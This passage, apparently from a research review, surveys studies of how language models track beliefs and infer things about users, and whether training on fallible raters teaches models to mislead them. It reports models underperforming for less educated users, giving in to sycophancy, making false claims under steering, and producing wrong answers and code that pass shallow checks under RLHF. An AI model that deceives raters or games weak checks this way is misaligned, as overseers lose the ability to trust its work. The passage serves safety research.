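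The best evidence comes from copying activations between two stories. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob comes second. The same question has the answer "coffee" in the first story and "tea" in the second. The researchers copied activations at the last token from the second story into the first. The model answered "tea" in all 80 cases when they did this after layer 56, as expected if the word had already reached that token, but it answered "beer" when they did it between layers 34 and 52.

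If the copied activations mean "first drink", the model should output "beer", because beer is the first drink in the story it is now processing. Beer is the wrong answer to both stories, and a model that had memorised answers or repeated the last drink named would not be expected to produce it.

Adding a sentence such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions" changes the model's answer about what Carla believes the bottle contains from "unknown" to "beer." Prakash and colleagues swapped activations between a story with this sentence and one in which she could not observe him. Swapping the activations at that sentence changed the answer when done in layers 10 to 23. Swapping them at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those two ranges, the answer changed only when both swaps were made together.

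That pattern fits another lookback. By the middle layers, the model has put one half of the ticket at the sentence and the other at the question, so changing only one creates a mismatch. The model seems to use the ticket to fetch the label of the character Carla can see, although the researchers note that stories with two characters cannot settle this.

Most of this machinery isn't specific to minds. A model could use the same labels to track which country each of two people visited. Still, the machinery resembles the record of who last saw what in Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind. The visibility step makes it belief tracking as defined here, because that step changes what the model retrieves for Carla when her access changes.

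The stories make the problem easy in two ways. First, they state explicitly who can see whom, and GPT-4 also did well once a story stated what Anna had recognised. Second, in this template, a character who cannot see the other's actions is ignorant rather than mistaken, so the model never has to keep a false belief separate from what is true. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism extends to the set of stories that includes Noor's, which do contain false beliefs. Their swaps also used only stories that the model answered correctly, so the results help explain how the model succeeds but provide little evidence of how often it does.

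### A shared slot and a switch

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied the conflict directly. Their central item is as short as a story can be:

Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red.

The model then completes one of three sentences: "Anna thinks the cup is ...", "In fact the cup is ..." or "The cup is ...". The researchers wanted to know where the model separates the colour Anna believes the cup to be from its real colour, between reading the item and answering. They used open models from three families, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2, with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

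The researchers first looked for where the model holds the colour. Swapping all the activations at a token moves a lot of information at once, so they searched for a small set of directions, eight in this case, whose swap best transfers the answer, out of the thousands that make up an activation. Suppose one run has "Anna believes the cup is blue" and another has "red". If copying just those eight directions from the red run makes the blue run answer "red", those directions control the colour. The researchers call them a *value slot*.

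Anna's belief can reach the model in two ways. The text can state it, or the model may have to infer it, as in this item:

Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is ...

Steele and colleagues searched for a slot using only stated beliefs and tested it on inferred ones, then did the reverse. They measured *transfer*, the slot's effect on the new kind of belief divided by its effect on the kind used to find it. For example, a slot found using stated beliefs that flips all of them and 74% of inferred ones has a transfer of 0.74.

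On models without instruction tuning, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, and random directions had no effect. Stated and inferred beliefs therefore end up in largely the same place. The match is not perfect, since the two sets of eight directions have only about three in common. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the slot for stated beliefs also transferred to inferred beliefs at only 0.47, though transfer from inferred to stated beliefs was 0.89.

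Models arrive at the two kinds of belief differently. When the researchers rewrote Carol's story so that she saw Ben and not Anna, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of 200 cases, and Mistral-7B in 99.5%. When they added a sentence about who saw what to items with a *stated* belief, Qwen's answers did not change, and Mistral's changed in 5% of cases. The model's answer about Carol's belief therefore depends on what the text says she saw. This test needs no access to activations, and its result may be the most important in the study for modelling a rater. Steele and colleagues think the models infer Carol's belief through the visibility lookback that Prakash's group described, but they did not trace that step.

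In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini usually revised a person's stated belief based on what the person saw next. After reading that someone believed an object was one colour, the model usually reported that they believed it was the new colour if they watched it being repainted (91%), and the old colour if they did not (84%).

### Where belief parts from fact

The slot holds a colour without marking whether it is the cup's actual colour or the one Anna believes it to be. A slot found with "Anna thinks the cup is ..." also controlled "In fact the cup is ...", with a transfer of 89% to 95%, and the reverse held as well. OLMo-2 was slightly lower in one direction, at 85%.

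In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the colour word classified with 100% accuracy whether the word came from the clause about Anna or the clause about reality. But the directions that control the answer don't carry this information, so the probe result alone would have been misleading.

Steele and colleagues found the separation at the last token of the incomplete sentence, where another small set of directions, which they call the *router*, selects which colour the model reads out. To find out what the router carries, they copied it from a sentence about someone else's belief, with a different object and colour, such as "Dan believes the ball is green", into "The cup is ...". Models normally complete that sentence with the real colour, red.

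After the swap, the model said "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be. It would have said "green" if the router carried a colour, so the swap had passed on the instruction to answer from someone's belief and nothing about green. The swap worked in every case on all the models, and so did the opposite swap, from belief to reality. Belief and reality have separate routers. Applying one in place of the other had at most 28% of the normal effect, under the 30% limit the researchers had set before running the Mistral and OLMo-2 experiments.

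This arrangement would explain a common mistake, in which a model has both colours in memory but answers from the wrong point of view. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have made this mistake with the transparent bag, but nobody has checked because neither model is open.

The paper also reports that performance jumps with model size. On items like Carol's, three models of about 3 billion parameters failed, mostly by naming the colour mentioned last, while three models of 7 billion succeeded in either order. Qwen was the only model family in both groups. Part of the jump comes from how the researchers asked, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reached 87% on items like Carol's after four worked examples, whichever painter came last. The examples did not help it keep Anna's belief separate from a contrary fact, and its answers to those items became more dependent on word order. The change between 3 and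 7 billion parameters is therefore better evidence about keeping a false belief separate from fact than about inferring a belief from what someone saw.

### Could the search have invented the slot?

A method that searches thousands of directions for ones that change a model's answer may find some even if the model never uses them. Sutter and colleagues raised this problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). To guard against it, Steele and colleagues allowed only linear directions, compared every effect with that of random directions, and tested on items that the search had not seen.

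In their strongest check, they let the model run normally, without swapping, and removed the router from its activations. OLMo-2's accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero. When they removed the router for reality, its accuracy on reality fell from 100% to 2%. Removing eight random directions made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also collapsed, from a lower starting point. The models therefore probably use the router directions.

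The method selected directions only for their control over stated beliefs, but they also control inferred beliefs and facts. This transfer would be unlikely if the directions were accidental, so it is further evidence that they are not.

The short, uniform test items are a more serious weakness. The experiments use only a few sentence patterns, a small set of colours and fewer than 100 test items for each swap. Within these limits, the researchers randomised the order of the clauses so that a model could not pass by naming the last colour, and they gave it worked examples worded differently from the test items. When they replaced colours with materials, transfer was 94% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. A router found with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", though they tested this on only one model.

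Copying the belief router into a sentence that already asked about belief partly disrupted Qwen's answers, though it should have changed nothing. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the basic accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of items, while the 14-billion-parameter model met them on all five. The transfer itself was stable throughout.

I would expect the slot and router to survive in some form in longer texts, but these experiments cannot show that they do.

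### Longer stories and beliefs about beliefs

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from longer stories and larger models, using a cruder method. The researchers stopped each of two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, from attending to one paragraph at a time and measured how much less probable its original answer became. Both models answered without reasoning first.

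Many questions about nested beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, are easier than they look. If Amy and Ben watched the last move together, that one event determines both layers of belief, and a model can answer without tracking the two people separately. In Hi-ToM, an older benchmark with up to four layers, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions depend on a different event for each layer. You et al. wrote stories in which every layer depends on its own event.

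They also sorted the questions by whether a simpler answer, such as the cake's actual location or what Ben himself thinks, happened to be right. Gemma scored 64% and Qwen3 56% when it was, but both scored 10% when it was not. A high overall score on nested beliefs can therefore come largely from questions where a simpler answer happens to be right.

The correct answers depended on the right evidence. Hiding the paragraph that determines the answer to the full question made Gemma's answer about 18 million times less probable on a typical item, and Qwen3's about 180,000 times less probable, while hiding random paragraphs changed almost nothing. Many wrong answers were correct for a shallower question, such as where Amy thinks the cake is instead of where she thinks Ben thinks it is. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3, the answer depended most on the paragraph that determines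 the answer to the shallower question, so the models were tracking what someone had seen but did not account for the last person in the question.

These results describe models that answer without reasoning first. Four commercial models averaged 20% on the four-layer questions when they answered directly and about 60% when they could reason first. Modelling a rater rarely takes four layers. Two may be enough even for a rater who skips a section because she thinks a colleague has checked it.

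### Damaging heads and parameters

Researchers can also disable part of a model and see which abilities it loses. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used an AI research agent to look for attention heads that matter for belief in Pythia, a family of small open models. The test items contrast a fact the model learned in training with a belief stated in the prompt, for example that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey.

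In the version with 1 billion parameters, disabling one attention head cut accuracy on what James believes from 86% to 34% but barely affected the model's general ability to predict text. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on what was actually true from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on the belief rose to 100%. This split between belief and reality resembles the one between Steele's two routers.

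But a model can answer the belief question here by copying "Los Angeles" from the prompt, without working out what James has seen. When Steele and colleagues gave a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters an item like Carol's, it named the last colour. So a model can have heads that separate James's claim from the facts and still be unable to track what anyone saw.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed parameters instead of activations. They selected the parameters that mattered most for false-belief stories, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary text, and replaced those that remained with average values. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters this way clearly lowered its scores on the stories, while random changes did not.

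This small set of parameters seems to serve more than theory of mind, because the same changes made the models worse at copying a sequence of words and, in most cases, at a general test of knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to the way many models encode the position of each word. They found no such set of parameters in Jamba, which does not use that scheme. If belief tracking relies on labels for order of appearance, as Prakash's group found, disrupting how a model encodes position could plausibly impair it along with many other abilities, but this connection is untested.

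### Whether such a state is a belief

Even if Steele and colleagues are right about the slot and the router, someone could still deny that the model believes anything about Anna. The researchers claim to have found internal states that control the model's output about her, but they leave open what those states amount to, including whether they are beliefs.

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025): accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model's representation of Anna's belief gets a mixed result. The model is accurate on these items, and the removal experiment shows that it uses the router to answer. Uniformity has some support, since the slot works for materials as well as colours. The evidence for coherence is the weakest. A model that represents Anna as believing the cup is blue should also predict that she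 will deny it is red, be surprised when she looks, and pick the wrong cup if someone asks her for a red one. The experiments ask only for a colour, so they don't test these further predictions. GPT-4o did poorly on roughly this kind of test in the study by Muchovej and colleagues.

As with the behavioural rules discussed earlier, a policy could exploit a rater's blind spot whether or not its internal state counts as a belief. Carol's case shows that a model's answer can change with what someone saw. The router shows that an internal state can shape the answer, though the evidence covers only a one-word answer.

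### From Anna to a rater

Anna, Bob and Carla are characters in short stories, and no experiment described here involves a rater. The text includes what each character saw or believed. A rater is outside the text, and a policy's only evidence of what she saw or believes might be a remark about her phone.

The last sentence of each item also determines whose view the model should give. Completing "Anna thinks the cup is ..." requires the colour Anna believes the cup to be, whereas summarising a drug report does not require stating what the rater thinks happened in the trial. The closest comparison to the summary is Steele's plain version, "The cup is ...", which models completed with the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. If longer writing works similarly, a model that knew the rater wrongly expected good news would still, by default, report that the trial failed.

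Training the model on her approval could change that default. If the model could already infer her beliefs from the prompt, it would only need to learn to write according to her version of events when she is the judge, much as Christiano and colleagues' human simulator does. None of these studies tested whether training does this, because none rewarded a model for pleasing anyone.

The same methods could test whether a policy uses belief tracking to mislead raters. Researchers could train a policy on approval from raters who read only part of the source until it invents a successful trial for them, then remove the router for belief and ask for another summary. If the invented result disappears, the policy was probably using the machinery that tracks Anna's belief about her cup. If it stays, the policy may have learned a fixed habit that doesn't require modeling the rater.

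## What models pick up about the person they are answering

A chatbot can infer things about the person it is answering only from her wording, the subjects she raises and anything she says about herself. If her approval later becomes a reward, she is also a rater, and what the model infers about her could affect which errors it makes in its answers to her.

### Guessing who is asking

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. They found no real conversations labelled with these details, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, such as one with little schooling. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of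 this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at that sentence's last token.

On synthetic conversations held back from training, the best probes were 94% to 98% accurate, depending on the attribute. The education probe reached 96%, even though GPT-4, which checked the conversations, could not identify a user's education unless the chat stated it. The probe may have relied on patterns produced by the models that wrote the conversations, which may not appear in real users' messages.

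The researchers then steered the model along directions from a second set of probes. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated answers under opposite settings, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings 93% to 100% of the time.

One of these changes affected a factual claim about flights to Hawaii. The model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's apparent socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. It could have recommended a cheaper route without saying anything false. The steering changed only the user's apparent type, so a model can make a false claim because of that type without representing whether the user could check it.

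Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, give a reason to doubt that probes accurate on artificial chats will also be accurate on real ones. They studied newer open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After each conversation they asked the model multiple-choice questions about its user, and they trained probes to predict the model's answers, whether or not they were true. Probes trained on prompts with an explicit cue about the user had a macro-F1 of at least 0.98 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Macro-F1 gives every category equal weight and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The comparison did not include Chen's probes, which were trained on role-played chats that are less artificial than a cue pasted in front of a task.

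Their own method starts from natural conversations. It compresses the activations *h* at the end of a conversation into a list *v* of 128 numbers, then adds *v* to the activations *h*₀ of a second copy of the model that has not seen the conversation:

v = Ah

h₀′ = h₀ + Bv

Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the second copy answers questions about the user as the model would after reading the conversation. Since the copy gets information about the conversation only through *v*, *v* has to contain the model's guesses about the user. Pushing Llama 3.1 along directions found in *v* changed the targeted guess in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for directions found in the raw activations and 13% for random ones. Pushing along the directions from *v* also changed the other guesses 37% of the time on average, so the guesses are not fully separate.

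A model's guesses about the user can affect whether it refuses a request, as well as its tone. When Holmov and colleagues shifted Llama's guess about the user's intent from adversarial towards benign, its refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Shifting its guess about the user's gender had no more effect than a random shift.

Of the 13 attributes in that study, tolerance of AI errors is the closest to a rater's blind spot. But the direction for high tolerance was nearly the same as those for benign intent, trust in AI and a conversational manner (average cosine similarity 0.91, where 1 means the same direction). The models seem to represent whether a user is friendly more than whether the user lets errors pass. None of the 13 attributes concerned what the user had read or could check.

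Other work also suggests that models respond to the type of rater more than to the individual. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models infer a user's demographic group from stereotypical topics, and for some groups continue to do so even after the user says she belongs to a different one. A model tracking the individual user should have given her statement more weight. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. An internal signal correlated with the change in recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics.

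Models can sometimes identify the user. Coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address in the prompt, and models can recognise some authors by their style. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that current models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher or to work at certain AI organisations. They may report less confidence about their own behaviour, treat potentially harmful requests with less suspicion and reason more often. The effects vary between models and individuals. A model that recognises a researcher might also use her published work to estimate what she knows, but these effects don't show that it does.

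### Less accurate answers for some users

Perez and colleagues (2022) reported that models gave worse answers to users who seemed less educated, an effect known as sandbagging. Their prompts described the user as "very educated" or "very uneducated". Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, extended the test to GPT-4, the then-current Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and compared the answers with those given without a biography.

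On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude and Llama were all significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native English speakers. The pattern was weaker on 1,000 science exam questions. Claude's accuracy fell for less educated users, Llama's fell reliably only for less educated users who were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small decreases could have been due to chance.

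Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions when the user's biography described a less educated non-native speaker, against 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the question seemed beyond the user's experience "in your small village". It had inferred what the user could understand based on the type of person described, and it withheld the answer instead of giving a false one.

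Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may contribute, because raters with less expertise probably prefer answers that confirm what they already think. The effect was stronger on questions about misconceptions than on science questions, which fits this explanation, but the science questions were also easier for the models, which left less room for a difference. The models may also be imitating the character in the biography. Claude wrote some replies in mock broken English, as if it were writing that character's lines, and a model that imitates an uneducated speaker may imitate her mistakes too. The researchers concede that their biographies exaggerate stereotypes. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the models' wrong answers are the ones that people of that background actually believe.

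Models can pick up cues about a user from their writing, even without a biography. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested markers of identity in users' writing and found that race, gender and age affected answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. On factual questions, models were more likely to shift towards a conservative view for older users and a liberal view for younger ones. These shifts follow a stereotype of the user's age group rather than the user's own beliefs, so an older liberal could get an error that fits a conservative's views.

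*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) looked for the source of such differences inside Llama 3.3 70B. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by up to 3.8% with the user's stated identity, but probes on its best attention heads recovered the facts with 86% to 87% accuracy for every identity. The model therefore seems to keep the right answer available but sometimes give a different one, much as Steele's models held both Anna's colour and the real one and selected between them. The differences here are small, and nobody has shown that the same router is involved.

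### Agreeing with a stated view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's views even when those views are wrong. In studies reviewed by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, models repeated users' political beliefs (Sharma et al., 2023), copied users' mistakes, and withdrew correct answers when users questioned them.

In these cases the user has stated her view, or at least her doubt, in the conversation. Suppose the rater of the drug report writes, "Good to see that the trial worked. Please summarise the report." A model that repeats her claim will match her false belief without having inferred anything about what she read. Because her message contains the mistake, copying it can do as much damage as tracking her beliefs would.

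A slightly different remark would show whether a model copies claims or tracks her beliefs. If she writes, "Until I reached page 150, I thought the trial had worked", the sentence still contains the false claim, but she no longer believes it, so only a model that copies claims might agree with it. A harder version would leave out her view and mention only that she had seen the press release announcing success. To agree with the press release, the model would then have to infer what she thinks from what she saw.

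### What this particular user knows

A model can also learn about a user by asking. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested whether models can discover a user's unstated preferences through conversation and then use them in a response. They generally could, though success varied a good deal with the task. Another language model simulated the users, and the test did not cover what users knew.

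Kowalyshyn and Scheutz of Tufts University studied knowledge more directly in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, using recordings of real teams. In each team, a searcher looked for boxes in a building while a director with a deliberately incomplete map gave guidance over an audio link. The researchers took six of these dialogues, totaling 1,142 utterances, and asked for a running record of what each partner believed, wanted and had committed to do.

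Three models and a pair of people made this record from the words alone. A second pair also watched video from the searcher's head camera, and their version served as the correct record. A language model then compared the other records with it and flagged mismatches. The published counts for the six dialogues add up as follows:

| Who kept the record | Beliefs or goals without support | Missing updates | Contradictions between partners | All mismatches | Flags that were correct |
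|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without video | 233 | 383 | 958 | 1,577 | 52% |
| o3-mini | 645 | 394 | 181 | 1,238 | 88% |
| Gemma 8.5B | 446 | 1 | 813 | 1,265 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,510 | 930 | 931 | 3,396 | 73% |

The people who had no video may have done better than o3-mini and Gemma, even though their record has more flagged mismatches in total. A manual check of one dialogue (last column) found that nearly half of the mismatches flagged in the human record were not real. If the same rates held for all six dialogues, about 830 of the human mismatches would be real, against about 1,000 for Gemma and 1,080 for o3-mini. Each model also judged its own record, and Claude judged the human one, so some of the differences between rows may come from the judges.

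Another reason the column of contradictions is hard to interpret is that, with a faulty map, the director and the searcher may really have disagreed, and a good record should show it. The paper defines a contradiction as the two partners holding opposing beliefs about the same thing, which includes these real disagreements.

The difference in unsupported entries is more informative. Every model credited the partners with beliefs or goals that the correct record did not support, and did so more often than people given the same transcript. Even if every flag against the human record was right, this is still where the models fell furthest behind people. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz found that the models had most trouble with spatial reasoning and with the hesitations and false starts of ordinary speech. The trouble with spatial reasoning matches the weakness on perception in the story tests. A policy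 that credits people with unsupported beliefs might assume a rater had read a table that never loaded on her phone.

The models in this study were observers with no decision to make. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz believe theirs is the first study to test models' theory of mind by tracing beliefs through real dialogue, which suggests how little evidence there is. A direct test of the rater's case would keep the user's background and wording the same, change only which pages she had opened, and check whether the model's explanations or errors changed as well. None of the studies of users described here did that.

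### How much does knowing the person help?

Persuasion research can measure how useful information about a person is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models. Most of them talked with a model instructed to persuade them on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

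The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. They put the participant's initial opinion and her explanation of it into the prompt, or they trained the model on conversations that included such information together with demographic and political details, or they used those details to help choose replies. These are the average gains, next to those from other changes:

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
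|---|---|
| Personalise the conversation | 0.43 |
| Use a model trained with ten times the computation | 1.59 |
| Tell the model to argue from facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choose replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Use a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Personalisation added at most one point in any version, so most of the effect did not depend on the extra information about the participant.

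The reward model is the closest of these to training on a rater's judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to move opinion the most. In the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, although nothing in the procedure rewarded inaccuracy. The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims, since a model told to invent evidence made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

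The 0.43 figure measures only what background information adds to an ordinary conversation, so models may still have gained from attending to the individual in other ways. Even without personalisation, the model could read what the participant wrote and reply to it. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and some of that advantage may have come from answering the person's own objections. Some may also have come from length, since conversations averaged seven turns and had room for more arguments.

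A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with expert human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence relative to a control group, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

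The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who said they relied on facts. That comparison relies on the persuaders' own descriptions and was not randomised, but it gives no sign that more attention to the individual would have made them more persuasive.

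Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Nearly all readers seem to share this weakness, so a policy can exploit it without information about any of them.

Five to ten months later, the models' average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for a rater, because she gives her judgement soon after reading.

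Changing someone's opinion on immigration differs from getting a rater to approve a false summary, however, because the rater may be able to check the summary against pages she has read. The personal information in the 2025 experiments also covered people's views and demographics but not what they had read, so the small gain is little evidence of what a model could do if it knew that. Changing readers' opinions on average took little knowledge of any one reader, but o3 rarely won at MindGames unless the prompt told it what the target knew and wanted.

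## Experiments that train models on fallible raters

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on the approval of raters who reliably miss some errors. These experiments are closer to the half-read drug report than tests with stories, games or conversations are, because the rater's approval changes the model. The evidence each experiment can give about tracking depends on what the model could learn about its rater, and in most of them it could learn nothing.

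### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a stated problem. Both tasks have a known right answer, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

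Automated rewards replaced human raters during this training. For the questions, the reward came from one of two models. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on this task, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. For the programs, the researchers observed that people check code by writing a couple of simple tests, 2.4 on average, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

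Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' mistakes | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
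| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last column, the false-positive rate, covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of problems cannot explain the rise. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes with either model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the evaluators had not become lazier.

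The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the invented evidence supported its answer better. The trained model also selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong choice, and it contradicted itself less. In the programming task, training made the generated programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branches, and they contained fewer of the errors that people look for first. One wrong program generated after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version generated before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

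As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on a reward for correctness itself. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. In the question-answering task, this reward ignored the models' arguments, so they stayed unconvincing and readers often chose "not sure", which counted as not approving. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the misleading outputs.

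### What the model had to know about its evaluators

Nothing in the model's prompt described a rater. The same reward applied to every output, so one way of writing was enough for everybody, as expected from Lang and colleagues' theorem.

The programming result can be explained without assuming that the model anticipates evaluators' tests. The wrong programs passed tests that the evaluators had not yet written, and Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict such tests. But the evaluators' tests were of the same simple kind as those used for the reward. A wrong program that works on small, ordinary inputs will pass two easy tests during training and four easy tests from a student later, whoever the student is, because neither set includes the inputs on which it fails.

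Something similar probably happened with the arguments. The reward models had learnt from people's choices which arguments people find convincing, so an argument that received a high reward also had a good chance of convincing a reader.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but here it did little better than guessing. This result is only weak evidence that the model has no internal signal that its output is misleading, because a method that worked on a planted flaw could easily miss a different signal.

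### A grader without the story

*Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" Valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) argued that much of the effect came from faults in the training code. In the question-answering task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could not check claims about the text.

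The model being trained received little more of each passage, because the code cut its text to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. When they reran the original experiment, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

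They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage available to both the model and its grader. They used the newer Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 cannot take in such long texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy ended at around 70%, compared with about 50% in the original version. The write-up gives two starting points, 49% and 36%, but the gain is large from either.

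In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompts but again withheld the full passage. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the passage matters. But the original experiment's drop in accuracy as reward rose did not recur, so the missing passage cannot fully explain that drop. Their definition of reward hacking also requires correctness to fall, so it excludes a model whose arguments grow more convincing while its accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. Nobody showed the new arguments to human readers, so it is unclear whether they would mislead anyone.

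The new prompts also told both the model and its grader that an automatic checker would mark any quotation that did not appear in the passage. If the checker worked as described, the grader would no longer miss invented quotations, as it had before. The model had more information about its grader than in the original experiment, including a list of what the grader valued, and it still became more accurate. Knowing what a rater checks helps a model mislead her only if she fails to check something that matters.

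According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators often cannot check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned this design choice and presented the training as standard practice. That is a good reason not to treat the question-answering figures as an estimate of what ordinary training does. The figures are still useful as evidence about training on the approval of a grader that lacks information. The grader never saw the passage, just as the rater in the earlier example never reached the drug trial, and training on its approval made wrong answers more convincing to people.

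The critique also rules out one explanation of how the model misled readers, namely that it compared what they would believe with what was true. On most questions, the model had no way of knowing what was true either, so it could not have made that comparison.

The control run slightly weakens the critics' argument, because correctness rose when the model was rewarded for correct answers. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model must have found some clue to the right answers, perhaps in the wording of the options or, for a few questions, in the remaining text. The flawed reward did little to encourage the use of such clues.

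The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense programs. They would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the training.

### Users whose approval is easier to win

Carroll had earlier co-led an experiment in which the model did get information about who was judging it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama, played each user and scored the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-scoring sixteenth as bad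 ones, then repeated the process.

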